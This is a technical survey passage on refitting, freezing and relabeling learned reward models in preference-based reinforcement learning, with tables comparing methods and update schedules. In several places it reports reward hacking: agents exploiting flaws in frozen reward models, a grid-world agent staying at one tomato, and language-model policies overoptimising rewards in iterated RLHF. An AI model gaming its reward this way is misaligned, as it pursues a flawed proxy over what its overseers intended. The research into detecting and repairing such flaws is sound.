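RISE processes the current image with an encoder that trains as usual. An LSTM also reads the last 160 observations through a second, fixed encoder, by default an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs. Because this encoder is fixed, the agent encodes each image with it only once and stores the result as 512 numbers. A million of these encodings take up 2 gigabytes. The LSTM still trains, so RISE doesn't store its hidden states and instead recomputes them from the 160 stored encodings each time.

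With the original settings of both methods, RISE needs 512 passes through the trainable encoder per batch, compared with 15,360 for R2D2. This overstates the saving, because R2D2 updates 5,120 Q-values per batch and RISE only 256, so RISE uses two passes per value and R2D2 uses three. But R2D2's values come from only 64 sequences, so many are strongly correlated, and the first value in each sequence has 40 steps of context. Giving each of RISE's 256 values a full 160 steps of context with a trainable encoder would take about 82,000 passes.

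Clark, Evers and Hare also tried using the agent's own encoder for the stored encodings, even though it keeps changing. Their buffer holds about a million transitions and the agent makes one update per 64 new ones, so the oldest encodings came from weights about 16,000 updates old. Performance was only slightly worse. A slowly moving average of the encoder did worse than the encoder itself, even though its outputs change less, which suggests that drift was not the main cause of the drop. Adding stored states or a further burn-in to the 160-step context had little effect.

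These tests used five Atari games with three runs each. They also involve a milder kind of staleness than that of a reward model. A stale encoding misrepresents one image, and the LSTM still processes it with current weights. A stale hidden state was computed by running the old weights over the whole history, and any error can build up from step to step.

When a reward model scores images, keeping the image encoder fixed avoids much of the computation in relabeling. After a refit, the LSTM still has to run through every episode in order, but it reads stored encodings, which saves 400,000 passes through the encoder for the example buffer. On Walker, the input is 30 numbers, so there is no compute-heavy encoder to skip.

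### Freezing the memory and refitting the output layers

The same idea can go one step further for reward models: freeze the recurrent part as well and refit only the layers that turn the hidden state into a reward. The model is then

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R_\phi(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}),$$

where $F$ stays fixed and each feedback session changes only the weights $\phi$. Stored hidden states remain exactly right, and relabeling works as it does for a Markovian model, one transition at a time and in any order. The policy and critic benefit too, because their augmented state keeps its meaning. A refit can't flip the sign of the unit that stores the key.

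Refitting also takes less compute, because the dataset can store the clips' hidden states. A pass over 1,400 comparisons then takes 140,000 independent evaluations of the output layers instead of about 1.5 million recurrent steps.

With $F$ fixed, the model can't learn to remember anything new. If two histories lead to the same state and the same hidden state, the output layers give them the same reward whatever $\phi$ is. For example, new output layers couldn't have repaired the drift in Early and colleagues' best Key model, because its hidden state doesn't distinguish an agent that has waited long enough at the treasure from one that has the key. Further comparisons would reveal the error, but correcting it would require changing $F$.

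The outcome therefore depends on what the memory contains when it freezes. *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings* (2021) describes an agent that freezes the lower layers of its image encoder during training and then stores their outputs instead of images. The justification is that lower layers tend to settle early. That argument is less convincing for a reward model's memory, because early comparisons mostly show clumsy behaviour. If no agent has yet reached the treasure, no comparison trains the model to remember the key.

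One could instead train the memory without labels by having it reconstruct where the agent was earlier in the episode, which requires a record of the visit to the key zone. Training it to predict the next state wouldn't help, because in Early and colleagues' formulation the hidden information never affects how the environment behaves, so the network can do this from the current state and action without storing the key.

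Clark, Evers and Hare found that performance was significantly worse when they removed the trainable encoder and relied on the fixed one alone, so this design may also need a trainable stream. In a reward model, the skip connection that Early and colleagues used can serve as that stream, since it gives the output layers direct access to the current state and action. Those layers can then learn anything about the present step and depend on the frozen memory only for the past.

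A compromise is to add a few new memory units when the old ones are inadequate. Only the new units would have to be computed over the stored episodes, and the policy's existing inputs would keep their meaning. No one seems to have tested either version in preference-based learning with a changing reward model.

### A window instead of a memory

A reward model can also do without a hidden state and reread the recent past each time. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compute each reward from the last $H$ steps:

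$$r_t = R_\psi(s_{t-H+1}, a_{t-H+1}, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

Refitting the reward model then makes the stored rewards stale, but there are no hidden states to recompute, and each reward requires at most $H$ steps of history. If the beginning of an episode has been lost, only the first $H-1$ surviving steps have an incomplete window.

Kim and colleagues used clips of 100 steps, which last three seconds. Their transformer gives each step a reward based on the steps up to that point. It predicts the judge's choice from a weighted average of these rewards, with weights that depend on the whole clip and tend to peak at critical moments, such as when a robot flips over. The agent receives the rewards without the weights, so the sum it maximises isn't quite the weighted average fitted to the comparisons.

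In the Key episode with a pickup at step 12, however, a 50-step window includes the pickup only through step 61, so the model gets no information about the key for the last 38 of the 80 steps in the treasure zone. A 100-step window covers the whole Key episode but only a tenth of a Walker episode.

The window is defensible when the judge sees only 100-step clips, because the judge can't react to anything before the clip either. The comparisons then contain no direct evidence about longer dependencies, and a model with a longer memory would have to extrapolate. Learning these dependencies would require both longer clips and a longer window.

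*PrefMMT* uses the same sliding window with a different transformer, which processes states and actions separately before relating them to each other. The paper compares the models on fixed datasets, with 100 human comparisons per task and five runs. Each score is an average over four tasks. Meta-World scores are success rates, and on the other benchmarks 100 means expert performance.

| Reward | AntMaze | Locomotion | Meta-World |
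|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian model | 17.3 | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| LSTM | 9.4 | 66.9 | 62.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 41.1 | 83.0 | 62.3 |
| PrefMMT | 56.4 | 88.3 | 73.1 |
| Benchmark's own reward | 48.8 | 76.0 | 62.6 |

In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, both window models did far better than the LSTM, which did worse than a model without memory. So a limited window does not necessarily make a reward model worse, at least when nothing beyond the window matters.

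Kim and colleagues also used a scripted judge that just added up the benchmark's reward for each step. Preference Transformer still averaged 50.0 on AntMaze, compared with 26.3 for the Markovian model, so the gains don't prove that the judges' preferences depended on history. Kim and colleagues think information about the past helps the model produce rewards that are easier to learn from.

Most of these experiments fit the reward model once, but Kim and colleagues refitted theirs repeatedly in a backflip experiment, a rare case of relabeling with a reward that depends on history. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, first explored for 10,000 steps. Kim and colleagues then collected 100 human comparisons, refitted the transformer and relabeled the replay buffer, and repeated this every 10,000 steps. Hopper learned a double backflip after three sessions, while an agent with a Markovian reward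 model failed to learn one. Relabeling 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions with 100-step windows means reading at most 6 million transitions, which takes little compute. The experiment shows that relabeling can work with a history-dependent reward that is refitted during training, but it doesn't include a run without relabeling.

### Rewards from a past that the policy can't see

In their experiments on fixed datasets, Kim and colleagues used these history-dependent rewards to train a policy and critic that received only the current state. The augmented state is meant to solve this mismatch, but the policy did well without it, averaging 49.35 on AntMaze, compared with 58.79 when trained on the benchmark's own reward. This is probably because the robot's state already includes its position and orientation, so the history adds little that the policy needs. The Key task would be much harder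 for a policy that receives only the current state.

Kim and colleagues then gave the policy and critic a little history, by adding the reward predicted for the previous step to their input. The averages over eight runs fell:

| Reward model and tasks | Current state only | With previous reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer, AntMaze | 49.35 | 37.79 |
| LSTM, AntMaze | 24.29 | 19.96 |
| Preference Transformer, locomotion | 83.72 | 76.91 |
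| LSTM, locomotion | 70.98 | 51.92 |

Their explanation is that the learning algorithm, implicit Q-learning, was designed for Markovian problems and all its settings were tuned for them. That is plausible, but they didn't retune the settings to check. On one of the Hopper datasets, the added input instead raised the score from 69 to 80 with Preference Transformer and from 39 to 56 with the LSTM, although the runs varied so much that this could be chance.

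The experiment is also an unfair test of the augmented state, because a single number, the previous reward, is a poor summary of the past. On the way from the key to the treasure, the previous reward is 0 whether or not the agent has the key. The added input therefore gives the policy a new source of noise but not the information it lacks. Early and colleagues found that supplying the whole hidden state helped, but they used tasks where the reward actually depended on hidden information and agents that collected their own data.

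If the reward model reads the last 100 steps, the policy could read those steps directly instead of relying on the reward model's representation of them. Recorded states and actions don't change when the reward model is refit, so only the rewards would. On Walker, this would expand the policy's input from 24 numbers to 2,994. The agent could avoid this by compressing the steps with its own recurrent network, but that network's stored states would become outdated as it trains.

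## How often to update the reward model, and when to freeze it

The problems described so far all begin with refitting the reward model, so the simplest remedy is to stop refitting it. If the reward model is fixed, stored rewards never go stale and the buffer needs only one labeling pass. The critic can settle because refits no longer move its targets. If the reward model has memory, the stored hidden states also stay exact, and the policy's inputs keep their meaning.

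All this favours freezing only if the frozen rewards are accurate for behaviour that the agent has yet to learn. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives an error bound of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma) + \alpha$, where $\epsilon$ is the reward model's error, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the critic's own error. Freezing lets $\alpha$ shrink, but $\epsilon$ can grow as the policy moves away from the behaviour that people judged. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a rise in $\epsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.15 adds 10 to the bound.

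### Where freezing is already normal

In offline learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a reward model to human comparisons, uses it once to label every transition in the dataset, and then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning. The comparisons come from crowdsourced annotators who often disagree, so the reward model combines four sub-networks that can learn different criteria. Each reward is computed from a window of recent steps, but one labeling pass is enough because the model doesn't change after it is fitted.

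Freezing is reasonable here because the judges compare recorded behaviour and the policy learns from recorded behaviour too. Implicit Q-learning also avoids estimating the value of actions that aren't in the dataset, which keeps the policy close to behaviour that the reward model has seen. PrefMoE had the highest average score on locomotion, maze and manipulation tasks, but every method in the comparison used a frozen reward, so the result doesn't show whether freezing works better than refitting.

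### Collecting every comparison at the start

An agent that gathers its own experience soon stops behaving as it did early in training. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when the comparisons cover only that early behaviour. They gave the reward model all its comparisons at the beginning of training, using 700 scripted labels on the robot tasks and about 5,500 on the Atari games, similar numbers to those in their usual runs.

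The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A likely reason is that a beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so early clips show what to avoid much more clearly than what to aim for.

This is good evidence against freezing at the start, but it doesn't test freezing later. The paper's usual schedule comes fairly close to a late freeze. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the labeling rate had halved by two million steps. On Atari, it fell to about a tenth of its initial rate by the end of the run. The agents also learned on-policy, so refitting never left them with a buffer of stale rewards. An off-policy agent without relabeling would have gained more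 from a fixed reward.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents from a replay buffer and computed rewards at sampling time, so every batch used current rewards. They then froze the trained reward models and used them to train new agents. The new agents never did significantly better than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and some learned to exploit flaws in the frozen one. If a changing reward were very harmful even with current rewards in every batch, the new agents should have done clearly better. Flaws in the frozen models may have hidden a smaller benefit from freezing.

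McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied why new agents can fail on a frozen reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that total training ranged from one to eight million steps. Longer training gave the original agent higher returns but made new agents worse when they trained from scratch on the final reward model. The longest runs had produced mostly clips of good running and few of the transition from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest the reward model overfitted to good running and so gave untrained agents poor guidance.

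A reward model frozen early lacks judgements of skilled behaviour, while one frozen late may have too few judgements of clumsy behaviour. The second problem matters much less if the agent that trained with the model keeps training with it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) describes this kind of late freeze. Its agents receive new labels every 10 episodes, for 100 episodes on three tasks and 200 on a fourth, then continue training with the reward fixed. PEBBLE runs also train on a fixed reward if they continue after the last feedback session.

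A refit can also change the weight given to old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this for language models, whose reward models usually learn from the outputs of an early version of the model. As training changes the language model, the method refits the reward model with more weight on comparisons of outputs that the current version is likely to produce. Refitting after every few policy updates was enough to improve significantly on the baselines in summarisation and chatbot tasks. On Walker, reweighting could help once judges have compared at least a few strides, but it can't show how they would judge a gait that appears in no clip.

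### How the policy and the reward change each other

The feedback loop between behaviour and reward can correct mistakes, but it can also oscillate. Suppose judges prefer a Walker that leans forward to one that shuffles upright. The refitted reward model may reward leaning in general, so the policy leans further until it falls. Judges then favour staying upright in the next comparisons. The loop has corrected a mistake if the reward model learns that a slight lean is good and a large one is bad. But if the model goes back to rewarding an upright shuffle, the policy can swing between shuffling upright and leaning too far.

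*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports such swings in a standard preference-based method. In one task, a grid world where the agent should water all the tomatoes, the true reward function rewards only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, or about five rounds, the learned function rewarded every visit, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. Performance rose and fell in later rounds.

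Stale rewards can't have caused this, and relabeling couldn't have prevented it, because the policies learned on-policy with PPO, without a replay buffer. The method also started each reward model from new random weights, which may have made the swings larger than they would be in PEBBLE, which continues training the existing weights.

The loop can also get stuck. Another method in the same experiment started from a flawed reward function that rewarded the agent for standing at a sprinkler. Three tomatoes lay on the way there, and the agent's clips differed mainly in how many of them it visited. The comparisons therefore raised the reward around those three tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid.

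To tell correction from oscillation, an experimenter could keep a fixed set of clips from all stages of training and score them with every reward version. Let $\Delta_k$ be the list of changes in the clips' scores at refit $k$, after rescaling each version's scores to the same mean and spread so that arbitrary shifts don't count. The similarity between two successive changes is

$$c_k = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_{k-1}}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{k-1}\rVert}.$$

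Values near −1 mean that each refit undoes the previous one. If the changes also stay large, the reward is oscillating. For example, a shuffling clip's score is oscillating if it goes from 0.30 to 0.10, 0.28 and 0.12, but settling if it goes from 0.30 to 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02.

A single reversal may just correct an overshoot, so the judge should also compare the current policy's clips with clips from two rounds earlier. If the current policy wins 28 of 40 comparisons, it has almost certainly improved, because an equally good policy would win that many less than 1% of the time. If neither policy wins clearly over several rounds while the reward keeps changing, the refits are not improving the policy. The 40 comparisons use 3% of a budget of 1,400 and can also be used to train the reward model.

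### Repairing a given reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), offers a middle course between freezing a reward and relearning it. A person writes an imperfect reward function $r_{\text{given}}$, which stays fixed, and a network learns a correction $g$ from comparisons:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{given}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current sum and has the judge compare its trajectories with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It then fits $g$ by minimising

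$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, and $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction over a trajectory. The second term discourages changes to pairs that the given reward already ranks correctly. For pairs that the given reward ranks wrongly, the third term discourages changes to the trajectory the judge preferred. Suppose the given reward scores one trajectory 10 and another 7, but the judge prefers the second. The correction with the smallest penalty then lowers the first score and leaves the second alone.

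These penalties should also limit the arbitrary drift in rewards that refitting can cause, because adding a constant to every reward changes the penalties but not the preference loss.

The experiments used four tasks in which optimising the given reward produces bad behaviour. A scripted judge compared whole trajectories, except in the glucose task, where it compared thirds.

| Task | Flaw in the given reward | Steps per episode | Comparisons per round |
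|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid world | Pays for standing at a sprinkler | 100 | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | Pays for average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 300 | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 5,760 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | 192 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the standard preference-based method on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on every task, averaged over three runs. PBRR was less stable and reached lower returns when it used the ordinary preference loss instead of its three-part loss. Replacing the reference policy with an untrained one made little difference, so comparisons with behaviour from outside the loop seem to help even when that behaviour is poor.

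Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them. These policies came close to the best achievable return on the traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic policy tasks. Longer training did not hurt performance on traffic or pandemic policy, but performance on insulin dosing eventually deteriorated. A frozen reward that works well at one training length can therefore fail when training continues.

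PBRR's comparison budgets are large next to the 1,400 that PEBBLE used on Walker, and someone must first write a reward good enough to be worth repairing. PBRR also trains a policy in every round, which avoids a buffer of stale rewards but requires a lot of experience. An off-policy version could store the hand-written rewards permanently and recompute only $g$. This wouldn't reduce the number of network evaluations by much, but it might make each refit less disruptive.

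### What the update interval trades off

If the reward model is refit rarely, the agent spends longer optimising a reward that no one has checked against its current behaviour. More frequent refits require the experimenter to relabel the replay buffer more often and give the critic less time to adjust before the reward changes again.

Delaying early updates to the reward model may do lasting harm. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of reward fitting and policy training for language models. Policies tended to exploit errors in the reward model less in later rounds, but the gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, while policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early exploitation. These results favour correcting the reward model early and freezing it once further rounds bring little improvement.

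Theory gives some support for collecting comparisons in batches. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) analyses an algorithm that can hold its policy fixed while it gathers a batch of trajectory pairs to compare. Over $T$ rounds, the algorithm's average shortfall against the best fixed policy is still guaranteed to tend to zero if the batch size grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The result gives a growth rate rather than a number of steps, and it doesn't cover the delay in a critic that learns from a replay buffer.

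Experiments have come close to testing the interval without isolating it:

- *B-Pref* gave PEBBLE the same total number of comparisons in equal, growing or shrinking rounds. Growing rounds started at half the usual size and shrinking ones at double. Neither brought a big gain on most tasks, but the test varied the size of the rounds rather than their frequency.
- Hu and colleagues varied the feedback frequency on Walker-walk, and their method QPA beat PEBBLE and SURF throughout. They don't specify whether the total number of comparisons stayed the same.
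- McKinney and colleagues held the number of comparisons fixed, but a longer interval also meant more training in total.
- The tree-structured reward method gained nothing measurable from updating its reward more than once per batch of labels. This suggests that refits without new labels are not worth much, at least when they don't reweight the old ones.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares five methods under a fixed feedback budget on six control tasks, but leaves the preference-based methods on their default schedules. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied the update frequency while holding the number of comparisons fixed. A clean test would also fix the total training steps and the rule for choosing clips.

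### A few large rounds or many small ones

When the reward model has memory, each refit requires a full pass over the stored trajectories and changes the policy's inputs. An example is a Walker run with an LSTM reward model and 1,400 comparisons of 50-step clips from anywhere in an episode. The first round of comparisons comes after 10,000 steps of exploration, and about 200,000 steps of training follow.

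| | 5 rounds of 280 | 10 rounds of 140 | 100 rounds of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps between rounds | 40,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Average wait before the judge can see new behaviour, in steps | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Comparisons spent on the exploration phase | 280 | 140 | 14 |
| Recurrent steps to relabel, whole run | 0.45 million | 1.0 million | 10.9 million |
| Recurrent steps to fit, with one pass over the comparisons per round | 4.4 million | 8.1 million | 74 million |
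| Slowest critic errors left at the next refit | 37% | 61% | 95% |

Fitting and the demands on a human judge are stronger reasons than relabeling to avoid the 100 small rounds. At a tenth of a millisecond per sequential stage, 100 full relabeling passes take about 10 seconds. Fitting takes more computation, especially with many fitting passes per round. At three to five seconds per comparison, a human judge would have to come back 100 times for about a minute each, instead of five times for roughly 14 to 23 minutes each.

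The more serious cost is that the agent has only two episodes to adapt before its inputs change again. How much this matters depends on how far each refit moves the hidden states and rewards. Suppose each refit adds a random change of typical size $\sigma$ to the difference in value between two gaits, on top of the changes that the new comparisons call for. If a fraction $q$ of the critic's error remains at the next refit, the error just after a refit settles at about

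$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-q^2}}.$$

That comes to $1.1\sigma$ with five rounds and $3.2\sigma$ with 100. The small rounds do better only if each causes less than about a third as much random change as a large one. This is plausible if a small round also trains the reward model for far fewer steps, but not if every round trains it to convergence from new random weights.

For a Markovian reward model, frequent small updates are therefore a reasonable choice if each one changes the model only slightly. With a stateful model, the same random changes also affect the policy's inputs, and the policy has to relearn what they mean, so five to ten larger rounds followed by a freeze look like the better default, although no one has tested this. If the agent's behaviour is changing quickly, freezing the memory and refitting only the output layers would allow more frequent corrections without changing those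 inputs.

The experimenter can also decide when to refit by testing the current reward model on each new round of comparisons before training on them. If the model predicts the new labels about as well as it predicts held-out comparisons from earlier rounds, it still works for the agent's current behaviour, and the refit can wait while labels accumulate. Larger rounds make this check more reliable. At a true accuracy of 85%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 140 comparisons and nearly 10 with 14.

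The clips for this check must be sampled at random from recent behaviour, because the model's accuracy would be low on the uncertain pairs that PEBBLE picks by default, even if it predicted preferences well for most of the agent's behaviour. The check should continue after the freeze, with a few new comparisons from time to time, because a policy that keeps training can still find behaviour that the frozen model scores wrongly.
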